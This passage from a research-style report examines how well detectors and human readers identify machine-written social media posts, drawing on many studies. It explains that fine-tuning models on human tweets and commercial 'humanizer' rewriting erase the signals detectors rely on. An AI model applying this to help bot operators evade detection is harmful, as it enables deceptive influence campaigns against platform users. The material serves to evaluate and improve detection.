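|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 5% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 41% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 99% | 0.84 |

With ten posts per account, the platform's detector reaches an AUROC of 0.93 but would miss 59% of machine accounts. It needs about 50 posts per account to catch nearly all of them without flagging more human users.

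### When an account's posts resemble one another

Posts by one person are not independent samples of human writing. Some people always write formally, some discuss only medicine, and some use an app that changes their punctuation. If one of these habits causes a detector to misclassify a post, it will cause the same error on the person's other posts, and averaging won't remove it. Kirichenko found that formatting alone can flip a verdict, so an account that always posts through the same publishing template could get the same wrong verdict hundreds of times, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

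The last column of the table assumes that stable differences between accounts cause a fifth of the variation in scores, while the rest varies from post to post. Then n posts provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent ones. Twenty posts provide as much as about four independent posts, and the total can never exceed five, so the AUROC never rises above 0.85. The one-fifth share is invented, and the true share will depend on the detector and the platform, but any share above zero sets a ceiling of this kind.

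Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent texts, and it still guarantees detection given enough texts. The extension divides the texts into groups, such as paragraphs on different topics, and allows dependence within a group but not between groups. If a habit runs through a whole account, all the account's posts fall in one group, and the guarantee holds only if the dependence is weak compared with TV.

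### Watching an account over time

If a platform checks posts as they arrive and flags an account as soon as one post crosses the threshold, a human user's chance of being wrongly flagged grows with every post. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts and its errors are independent. A person then has a 63% chance of at least one false flag after 100 posts, and a 99% chance after 500.

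Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, avoid this with a running bet. The program starts with a stake of 1. For each new post, it draws a random text from a pool of human writing, scores both, and bets on the difference, using earlier rounds to decide which way to bet and how much:

new stake = old stake × (1 − bet × (score of human text − score of new post))

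The platform flags the account only when the stake reaches 100. If the account's scores have the same average as the pool's, no betting strategy can expect to make money, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many posts the account publishes and however often the platform checks.

Because human writers differ, Chen and Wang add an allowance, so the program counts only differences larger than a chosen size as evidence of a machine. This is the right way to handle an unusual human writer, but the size is hard to choose. If the allowance is too small, the program will eventually flag that writer, and if it is too large, the program may never flag a machine.

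Their own measurements show how small the margin for detection can be. They scored texts with Fast-DetectGPT, a ready-made detector based on token probabilities. Scores for human-written medical text differed from those for human-written news by an average of 0.32, and scores for GPT-3's medical text differed from those for the same news by 0.42, so most of the apparent machine signal came from the change of subject. With most of the scoring methods they tried, the program failed to identify GPT-3's medical text within 150 samples.

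In the main experiment, the program had to detect fake Olympic news written by three Google models. The three best scoring methods needed about 100 articles on average when Chen and Wang supplied ideal settings. When the program had to estimate the settings from the first few articles, many methods needed around 300, and some exceeded the promised false-positive rate. The models are now old, and detection would probably require more short posts than news articles.

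### Experiments with several posts per author

The idea of pooling tweets predates ChatGPT-style bots. In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) collected human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19, then fine-tuned GPT-2 and a similar small model to imitate them. Their best detector combined a neural network with measures of punctuation, sentence length and other style features, and a simpler one used only those measures.

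| Tweets judged together | Accuracy, combined detector | Accuracy, counts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 95.8% |

Pooling tweets clearly improved accuracy, though by less than theory predicts for independent posts. If scores were normally distributed, five independent tweets would have raised the combined detector's accuracy from 87.5% to 99.5%, a level it did not quite reach with 20. Some of the shortfall may come from having fewer training examples, since Kumarage and colleagues had 5,000 single tweets but only 250 timelines of 20. The test was also too easy in one respect, because when a user had too few tweets, the researchers filled the human timeline with other people's tweets, which averages out the personal habits that make real accounts hard to judge.

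Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, ran a much harder test on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog excerpts of 32 to 128 tokens, altering the machine-written ones to evade detectors. On altered Reddit comments, two ready-made detectors had average AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.70. A detector that compared writing style with 100 examples of the models' unaltered output averaged 0.95. A detector that compared meaning with the same 100 examples reached only 0.73, so the advantage came from style and not just from having examples.

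One type of alteration defeated every detector on single texts, including the style-based ones. When Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over several texts, the altered texts became detectable again at false-positive rates of up to 1%. On Reddit, texts altered by an earlier evasion method were detectable with five samples, while the hardest texts needed about 50. The hardest blog excerpts needed only about five.

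This is the best evidence that a gap too small to see in one post can still add up over many. The numbers are probably optimistic, though, because Rivera Soto and colleagues report the best of nine detectors for each sample size, and a platform would not know in advance which one that was. The Reddit test set contains one comment from each of 12,000 people, so the pooled human samples probably mix many writers, as some of Kumarage and colleagues' timelines did. A test on real accounts, each with its own stable habits, would be more convincing.

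Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that decisions about authorship should rest on several samples from a source, especially when a false accusation is costly. They note that Reddit and Amazon already keep their users' full histories. *PILOT* (2025), a system for customising social media feeds, pools posts because its detector, Binoculars, needs at least 64 tokens and most posts are shorter. The system gathers up to 900 characters of an author's recent text, roughly four 40-word replies, and gives no score to authors with fewer than 280 characters. It then shows the result on every post by that author for up to seven days, so a human-written post can be labelled machine-written because of the author's other posts.

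### Mixed accounts and scattered posts

Many accounts that use a model will not use it for every post. If only half of an account's posts are machine-written, the total variation distance between its output and human writing is halved, and the platform needs about four times as many posts to reach the same certainty. If one post in five is machine-written, it needs about 25 times as many. Chen and Wang tried a version of their test for mixed sources, which checks whether all the texts are human-written, and describe the results as encouraging. If such a test finds that some posts are machine-written, it does not show which ones.

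The order of an account's posts can help detection when the account switches once from a person to a model, for example after someone hijacks it. Kumarage and colleagues built timelines of 25 tweets that began with human tweets and ended with machine-written ones. They tracked stylistic features from tweet to tweet and looked for a point where several changed abruptly together. The method found the exact tweet in 82% of cases and came within two tweets in 89%. But it assumes a single switch, and someone who drafts every third reply with a model leaves no single point of change.

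An operator can also keep each account's history short, for example by publishing 1,000 replies as two from each of 500 accounts instead of all from one. In the bell-curve example, two posts give an AUROC of only 0.75. A platform can pool replies across accounts if it has separate grounds for thinking that one operator runs them, such as matching posting times or links between the accounts. It can't use the wording scores themselves to choose the group, because the 500 most machine-like accounts out of several million would have a high average score even if people had written every post.

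## Ready-made detectors and human readers on short posts

Most people who suspect that a model wrote a reply have only the reply, not dozens of other posts from the account or samples from the model. They can paste the reply into a ready-made detector or trust their own judgement. Some detectors, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers that companies have trained on human and machine texts.

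### Measuring how predictable a post is

A predictability detector uses a reference model, which doesn't have to be the model that wrote the post, to compute the post's perplexity. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the reference model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. If the four tokens of a very short post have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.4, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.61, 3.00 and 0.92. The average is 1.55, so the perplexity is e^1.55, or about 4.7. The detector flags the post if its perplexity is below a threshold, on the assumption that language models mostly pick likely tokens.

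Perplexity also depends on the subject. A chatbot's reply about an obscure local band contains names and details to which the reference model assigns low probability, partly because that model isn't given the prompt. Binoculars, a detector from 2024, corrects for this with two similar models. At each position, it calculates the average surprisal the second model would assign to tokens drawn from the first model's predictions. This is the surprisal to expect from machine text at that point. The score is the text's actual average surprisal divided by the expected average, and a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

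| Post | Actual surprisal | Expected surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reply about rail fares | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Machine reply about an obscure band | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
| Human reply about rail fares | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.11 |

Plain perplexity would rank the human reply as more machine-like than the reply about the band. The ratio puts the two machine replies together.

Both methods average over tokens, so they need a minimum length. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, the average surprisal was 2.66 for human texts and 1.41 for machine texts at a temperature of 0.7. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over 10 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.8, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts catches only 23% of machine ones. Over 64 tokens, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.3, and the detector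 catches 95%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that all people write equally predictable posts. The opening tokens of a post are also less informative, since the reference model has almost no context for them.

Sampling settings can make the method fail on texts of any length. At a temperature of 1, the machine texts in the same experiment were less predictable than the human ones, so a detector that flags low perplexity would miss them. Binoculars has the same problem. A higher temperature raises a post's actual surprisal, but changes the expected surprisal much less because that comes from the detector's own models at their ordinary settings. The ratio therefore moves towards the human range.

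### Training on labelled examples

A company that builds a classifier starts with texts that people certainly wrote, often old ones. It then has language models write texts on the same subjects and at similar lengths, so that the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the subject. A neural network learns to separate the two sets, much as the rail-fare classifier did, but with the text itself as input. Finally, the company chooses a threshold using texts it kept out of training. GPTZero, another commercial detector, builds its test sets from matched pairs like these, with prompts that vary the tone and structure, according to GPTZero's *AI Detection*.

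A trained classifier doesn't depend on one measure of predictability, so changing the sampling temperature affects it less. But it can only recognise habits that resemble those in its training texts. Early classifiers did badly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of the AI texts in a difficult test set, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

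Classifiers also need enough text. GPTZero requires at least 250 characters, or about 50 words, and Pangram's browser extension scans only items longer than 50 words. Neither would score the two replies about rail fares in the earlier example, which are 12 and 16 words long.

### Error rates below 50 words

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran the most useful independent test of commercial detectors on short text. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

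For each genre, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to maximize the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts in every genre and missed at most 2% of the machine texts from any model. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.2% and missed up to 4.5%. The GPT-2 classifier wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, which shows how unreliable an outdated classifier can be.

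About 160 of the human texts had fewer than 50 words. Originality.ai rejected some of these as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. The ranges in the table run from the easiest to the hardest of the four language models to detect.

| Genre, under 50 words | Human texts wrongly flagged, Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged, GPTZero | Machine texts missed, Pangram | Machine texts missed, GPTZero |
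|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.9% | 3.0% | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13.4% |
| Blog posts | 0% | 1.7% | 0–3.4% | 0–13.8% |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.5% | 3.3% | 0–6.7% | 6.7–20.0% |
| News | 0% | 0% | 0–22.2% | 0–44.4% |

The high miss rates for news come from only about nine passages per model, so Pangram's 22.2% means two missed passages. Across all genres and models, Pangram missed roughly 2% of machine passages and GPTZero roughly 9%. Pangram's error rate was close to zero for every model, while GPTZero missed about 2% of GPT-4.1's short passages and about 16% of Gemini's.

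Pangram's result is impressive, but it partly reflects the choice of thresholds. Jabarian and Imas picked them on the same texts they used for scoring, to show each detector at its best. For restaurant reviews of all lengths, the best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a review that scored 0.01 counted as machine-written. An ordinary user would not set the threshold there. Gemini's restaurant reviews scored on average only 0.80 higher than human ones. Since most of Pangram's scores are close to 0 or 1, about a fifth of Gemini's reviews probably scored near 0 and would have been missed at a threshold of 0.5. Gemini's reviews averaged 134 words, far longer than most replies.

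The machine passages were also easy to detect. The prompt gave a topic and a length and asked for clear, "human-like" writing. It included no persona or examples of real posts, and the models were not fine-tuned. One of the short passages that Jabarian and Imas print is Claude Sonnet 4's polite refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism, which no operator would post. GPTZero failed on the fine-tuned tweets that Dawkins and colleagues tested.

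Jabarian and Imas tested one form of disguise by passing every machine text through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram still missed no more than 5% of these texts in any combination of genre and model. Originality.ai missed up to 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

### Setting a cap on false positives

Detectors use different scales, so a threshold of 0.5 can be strict for one and lenient for another. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a platform or school first decide what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, which they call a policy cap. It then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how many machine texts each one misses.

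| Cap on false positives | Machine texts missed, Pangram | Machine texts missed, Originality.ai | Machine texts missed, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero missed 100% of the AI texts under a 0.5% cap on false positives because it gave 14 of the 1,992 human texts (0.7%) a score at the very top of its scale. No threshold could exclude those 14 and still flag anything, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Under a 1% cap, which allows the 14 errors, it does well.

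Setting a cap is sound, because it makes a detector's operators decide in advance how many false accusations they will accept. But a cap is reliable only for the kind of text it was tested on, and half of this corpus consists of novel excerpts averaging nearly 1,000 words. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged about 1.2% of human texts, more than twice the 0.5% cap it met on the whole corpus. The corpus has only about 160 human passages that short, so a single error amounts to 0.6%, and the test can't show whether any detector meets a strict cap on posts. As in the earlier example of a million posts, a false-positive rate of 1% makes most flags wrong when machine-written posts are rare.

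### Comments from before the chatbots

A platform can easily check a detector for false positives by running it on posts published before language models became available, since nearly all of them must be human-written. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, used this method to test several academic detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments. Their older comments date from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, so a few could be machine-written, but far too few to affect the results.

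The detectors included Binoculars, RADAR, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model that kept rewording machine text to evade it. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite the post and measures the changes, since models tend to alter human writing more than machine writing. Ghostbuster feeds token probabilities from several weaker models into a classifier. Before the test, Dutta and colleagues trained RAIDAR and Ghostbuster and set both to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in the training data. The table gives the share of 2019 comments that each detector flagged. Almost all of these flags were wrong.

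| Comments from 2019 | RAIDAR | Ghostbuster | Binoculars | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Republican forum | 11.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| Reddit, Democratic forum | 17.9% | 13.3% | 15.2% | 62.5% |
| Reddit, BlackPeopleTwitter | 8.7% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 72.9% |
| YouTube, Fox News | 14.8% | 18.6% | – | 65.6% |
| YouTube, Fox News, LGBTQ+ topics | 18.8% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 69.3% |
| YouTube, MSNBC | 16.9% | 21.4% | – | 69.2% |
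| YouTube, MSNBC, LGBTQ+ topics | 19.2% | 29.7% | 23.9% | 70.5% |

These rates are too high for moderating comments. Dutta and colleagues kept only comments of more than 50 tokens, after finding that the detectors made more false accusations on tweets and similar short posts. RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, set to a 1% error rate, had error rates between 9% and 30%. Retraining RAIDAR on its false positives helped a little, lowering its rate from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News comments and from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments.

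Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors disfavour liberal discussion and may silence Black and LGBTQ+ users. The evidence is most consistent for comments about LGBTQ+ people, which had higher false-positive rates than general comments in all nine comparisons (three detectors on three news channels). For Ghostbuster, the difference was at least eight percentage points. BlackPeopleTwitter, a forum for Black users' humour and discussion, had the highest rate on Reddit with RADAR and Binoculars but the lowest with RAIDAR and Ghostbuster. The evidence of political bias is weaker still. RADAR flagged the Democratic forum far more than the Republican one, but Ghostbuster did the opposite, and most of the differences between the news channels were within the margin of error. None of these comparisons controls for length or formality, so it is unclear what in the comments caused the errors.

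The audit doesn't contradict Jabarian and Imas, because it did not include Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged about 1 to 2% of old human reviews and blog posts of under 50 words, roughly a tenth of the usual rate in the audit. The better commercial classifiers are probably much better than those in the audit. GPTZero now puts the false-positive rate of its latest version below 0.03%, and at 0.002% for texts of more than 300 words. It offers prizes for proof that it is wrong, but only for human texts of 300 or 750 words. RAIDAR and Ghostbuster did not keep their 1% rate on a new kind of text, which is a good reason not to assume that any vendor's rate carries over to tweets. Running the commercial detectors on a large sample of tweets from 2018 would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

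### Whether people can tell

Readers might notice things that detectors do not, such as a reply that misses the joke. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, tested this with real Reddit threads from December 2023. They kept each thread's structure, usernames and approximate comment lengths, but had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write new text for every comment. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side, each with 1 to 16 comments, and had to pick the human one.

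After excluding people who failed attention checks, Bouleimen and colleagues analysed 1,205 choices from 203 participants. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). Accuracy peaked for threads of eight comments and fell back towards chance at 16, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully.

Bouleimen and colleagues describe this as passing the Turing test, since the models fooled people 39% of the time and the traditional bar is 30%. That bar means little, because a reader guessing at random would be fooled 50% of the time. AUROC is a more useful measure for comparison. It is the share of correct choices between a random human text and a random machine text, so these readers had an AUROC of about 0.61, with the pairs matched by subject. Detectors that Pagan and colleagues trained on samples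 from the same model labelled at least 85% of single replies correctly in the standard set-up, though on different texts.

When asked how they had decided, more than four in five of the participants who were right at least 80% of the time mentioned style, including politeness, formality and a lack of slang. About half mentioned content, such as users who agreed with one another too much or explained too much. About 14% mentioned length, even though the AI and human comments were of matching length, so people are evidently not always right about what gave a text away. Their other reasons fit what stylometry finds.

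Someone reading a real feed has no human-written version to compare a post with. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024). They showed 1,095 people two threads from an earlier experiment, each with an opening post and five replies, and asked them to click on every reply that a bot had written. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and each followed a written persona. The participants classified 42% of the replies correctly.

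This result depends heavily on what people expect, so it doesn't mean that they are worse than a coin at telling humans from bots. In the collection from which Radivojevic and colleagues drew the threads, bots had written 2,566 of the 3,025 replies, and the participants tended to assume that a reply was human. With that mixture, someone who labelled everything "human" would score about 15%, and someone who labelled everything "bot" 85%. The result does show that people who know there are bots in a thread still underestimate how many. Only 54 participants classified all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, and two did so in both, whereas coin-flipping would have produced about 66 and one.

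All of these models are old, and current ones are much better at following an instruction to write casually, so readers today may do worse. Practice may help. Jabarian and Imas cite research in which people with a lot of experience of AI writing identified it successfully, whereas most participants in these two studies were ordinary survey-takers. It is unknown whether that skill extends to one-line replies.

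### How much of social media is machine-written

Two detector companies have estimated how many posts are AI-written using their browser extensions, which label posts as users scroll. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) gives Pangram's figures for 1,002,627 posts that users had scanned since late April. Pangram flagged 13.8% of them as fully AI-generated, and 25.7% of those longer than 250 words. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) gives GPTZero's figures for 43 million posts. From July to October, GPTZero flagged 18% of the posts it scanned on five platforms. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube.

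Pangram and GPTZero roughly agree about X and Reddit, which is somewhat reassuring. But both companies sell detectors and benefit from high estimates of AI writing, and neither has a random sample. The posts come from the feeds of people who cared enough about AI writing to install a tool. Pangram counted only users who agreed to share their data. GPTZero's extension requires a login, and GPTZero limits free users to 100 scans an hour, so heavy paying users probably contribute more than their share. Feeds also show what a platform's algorithm promotes, so they are weaker evidence about everything people post.

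The mixture of posts also affects the totals. On Reddit, Pangram labelled 98.1% of replies as human but flagged 11.6% of the posts that start a thread. A sample with more replies would make Reddit look more human without any change in how people write.

In *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты* (Antipov, 2026), GPTZero flagged 5% of posts under 300 characters but 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000. People may write their own short posts and use a model for long ones, or the detector may miss more machine-written posts when they are short. These figures cannot separate the two explanations. GPTZero also doesn't classify very short posts. If its extension has the same 250-character minimum as the company's main site, the group under 300 characters contains almost no ordinary tweets or replies.

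Detector errors bias any such share in a predictable way. With a base rate of b, the detector flags b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR of all posts, and rearranging this gives the true share:

b = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The table applies the formula to GPTZero's 18% overall and to its 5% for short posts, under several assumed error rates.

| Machine posts caught (TPR) | Human posts wrongly flagged (FPR) | True share if 18% flagged | True share if 5% flagged |
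|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.03% | 18% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% | 18% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.03% | 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 2% | 28% | 5% |

False positives matter most when the flagged share is low. If a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags 5% of posts, all of the flagged posts could be human-written. In the audit by Dutta and colleagues, Binoculars flagged 15.1% of the Democratic forum's comments from 2024 and 15.2% of those from 2019, before ChatGPT was released, so the 2024 figure by itself is not evidence of AI use on Reddit.

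Missed posts lower the estimate and are harder to correct for. A company can measure its false-positive rate on old posts from the same platform, but it can't measure its true-positive rate, because nobody has a labelled sample of what unknown operators are posting. It is most likely to miss posts from adapted models. Pangram's misses also depend on which version of a model wrote the text.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a rise in flagged posts from about 10% in February to 19% in October. The February figure averages LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the October figure also includes Facebook and YouTube, so part of the rise may come from adding Facebook, where GPTZero flags a quarter of posts. The growth on LinkedIn alone, from about 30% in March to 42% in July (*AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn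 Posts Despite Slop Crackdown*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026), is more convincing, although the people using the extension may also have changed.

The overall share of posts that GPTZero flags as AI-written has stayed at 18 to 19% since July, and the company credits the platforms' measures against AI content. That may be right, but the share would also level off if machine-written posts kept increasing and more of them came from new or adapted models that the detector misses.

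## What fine-tuning and style imitation remove

Detectors miss many more machine-written posts when the operator has adapted the model. Dawkins and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on short posts, comparing ordinary chat models with copies fine-tuned on tweets. Fine-tuning usually cost less than a dollar and removed most of the patterns that detectors rely on.

### Why training on human posts works

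Fine-tuning on human posts adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability it gives each token in them. An assistant trained to be polite might give "lol" a probability of 0.001 at a point where a person wrote it. After hundreds of tweets, slang and irritable one-liners become more likely, and the assistant's usual phrases become less likely.

In effect, the program lowers the average surprisal of human posts under the model. That average has two parts:

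average surprisal = floor + excess

The floor is the surprisal that human posts would have under a perfect model of human writing, and no amount of training can lower it. The excess, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from human writing. It also limits the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine posts:

TV ≤ √(excess / 2)

The excess here is the total for a whole post, and the formula assumes that the operator samples from the model's own probabilities. If the excess fell to 0.02, TV could be at most 0.1, and no detector could be right more than 55% of the time on a balanced test set. So an operator who trains a model on human posts lowers the limit on every detector's accuracy, even without knowing how any detector works.

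### Tweets on eleven disputed topics

Dawkins and colleagues began with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Four chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Meta's small open-weight Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, then wrote 505,159 tweets on the same topics.

Dawkins and colleagues prompted models to paraphrase a human tweet or write ten variations on it. In other prompts, they gave only a short description of a topic and a stance, which they consider closer to how an influence campaign would work. They also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019 and gave it the same topic descriptions. Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours.

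To see what changed, Dawkins and colleagues compared each feature in human and machine tweets using an effect size from −1 to +1. This is the chance that a random machine tweet scores higher on the feature than a random human one, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means no difference, and they treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible.

| Feature | Unadapted GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
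|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Offensive language | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

An effect size R corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + R)/2. Emoji alone would therefore have separated unadapted GPT-4o from people with an AUROC of 0.96, but fine-tuning would have reduced this to 0.53. The contraction result is partly a measurement error, because people often write "cant" without the apostrophe and the software doesn't count it as a contraction.

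Fine-tuning did not remove every stylistic difference from human tweets. GPT-4o went from using too many hashtags to using too few, probably because many of the human tweets came from hashtag searches, while the tweets used for fine-tuning were on random subjects. Fine-tuning hardly changed the use of capital letters.

Fine-tuning brought the models' swearing back to a rate very close to the human one, although the training tweets were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter. About 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word. Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, found that toxicity remained a strong clue on X and Reddit even after adaptation.

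### Detection with samples from the model

Dawkins and colleagues first tested eight detection methods under conditions that favored detection. Seven of them measure how predictable a text is, and where possible these used the generating model itself as the reference. The eighth was RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, which they trained on human tweets and on tweets from the same model whose output it had to detect. RoBERTa did best. The table compares it with GPTZero, which they used as supplied, on test sets in which people wrote half the tweets. The fine-tuned models are those trained on 2,000 tweets.

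| Model | RoBERTa, unadapted | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPTZero, unadapted | GPTZero, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

GPTZero was as accurate on fine-tuned models as a detector that labels every tweet human. Shorter tweets may explain some of the drop in accuracy, since GPT-4o's averaged about 210 characters before fine-tuning and 150 after. But the other ready-made detectors also did badly, and the best of them, Binoculars, reached at most 61% accuracy on any fine-tuned model.

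RoBERTa's score of 71.6% on fine-tuned GPT-4o would be of little use for judging single tweets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RoBERTa caught 100% of unadapted GPT-4o's tweets and 12.9% of the fine-tuned model's. GPTZero caught 86% and 0.5%, respectively. If 5% of a million posts on a platform came from the fine-tuned model, RoBERTa would catch about 6,450 of the 50,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 9,500 human ones, so about 60% of its flags would be wrong.

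Pooling posts would help a defender with such a detector. If its scores follow bell curves, 71.6% accuracy implies that it catches about 12% of machine tweets at a 1% false-positive rate, close to the measured 12.9%. Averaging the scores of ten independent tweets per account would catch about 90% of machine accounts at the same false-positive rate. If stable differences between accounts cause a fifth of the variation in scores, it would catch about 43%.

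Detection also doesn't require a large remaining trace. An accuracy of 71.6% implies a TV of at least 0.43, and an excess surprisal of about 0.4 per tweet is enough to produce that. In a 40-token tweet, this is 0.01 per token, compared with an average surprisal of 2.66 for human text in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. A fine-tuned model can therefore be very close to human writing at every word and still be detectable over a whole tweet, if the detector looks for the right differences.

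### Samples from a similar model

A defender without access to the operator's private model might build a similar model and train a detector on its output. Dawkins and colleagues tested this approach by training RoBERTa on tweets from one model and testing it on tweets from another. The middle column of the table gives the best result when the detector was trained on tweets from a different fine-tuned model. The figures for detectors trained and tested on the same model differ slightly from those above because they come from separate tests.

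| Fine-tuned model to catch | Trained on its own tweets | Trained on another fine-tuned model | Trained on its unadapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 69.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.5% | 68.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 72.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.4% | 77.1% | 55.9% |

Samples from the unadapted model are almost useless for training a detector, even though the target model was fine-tuned directly from it. Training on samples from another fine-tuned model lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with using samples from the target model. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible unless the defender has the exact model. Their RoBERTa results support a milder conclusion, since samples from a similar model preserved most of the accuracy, although that accuracy was already too low to act on.

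But a real defender would probably do worse than the middle column. All the fine-tuned models learned from the same collection of tweets, and Dawkins and colleagues used the same prompts and human tweets throughout. They also didn't choose a single substitute in advance, and the best one varied from row to row. A defender would have to guess the operator's training posts, prompts and model.

The RoBERTa detector trained only on fine-tuned GPT-4o output was right just 67.9% of the time on unadapted GPT-4o output, which a detector trained on that kind of text catches almost perfectly. A platform would need training samples from both the fine-tuned and unadapted models.

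Predictability detectors gained even less from similar models. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs a reference model, had an AUROC of 0.82 on text from the Llama 3.2 1B model trained on 800 tweets when it used that same model as its reference. The AUROC was 0.69 when the reference was the version trained on 2,000 tweets, and 0.72 when it was the unadapted version. In three of the four comparisons of this kind, the unadapted model was the better reference. No reference model tested gave an AUROC above 0.56 against fine-tuned GPT-4o.

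### Human readers

Fine-tuning could have left oddities that people notice but detection programs miss. To check, Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to label tweets as human or AI-generated. They discarded the answers of 94 people who labelled an obvious chatbot phrase as human. The rest were right 61.2% of the time about tweets from GPT-4o without fine-tuning and 53.9% of the time about tweets from the fine-tuned version.

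The participants said they looked for formal language, correct grammar, generic content, and too many emoji and hashtags. These are sensible clues for an unadapted model, but fine-tuning removes them. People who know the usual signs of AI writing may therefore be too confident that a rude, badly punctuated tweet is human.

### Why Pagan and colleagues found less benefit

Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mixed effects and that no method made machine replies pass as human. Their experiment measured something different from Dawkins and colleagues', which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

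Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning after they had already put examples of the user's writing in the prompt, whereas Dawkins and colleagues added it when the prompt had only a topic description. Examples remove some of the same signals as fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had less left to remove in Pagan and colleagues' experiment. When GPT-4o wrote variations on a human tweet, RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 99.9% for tweets written from a topic description.

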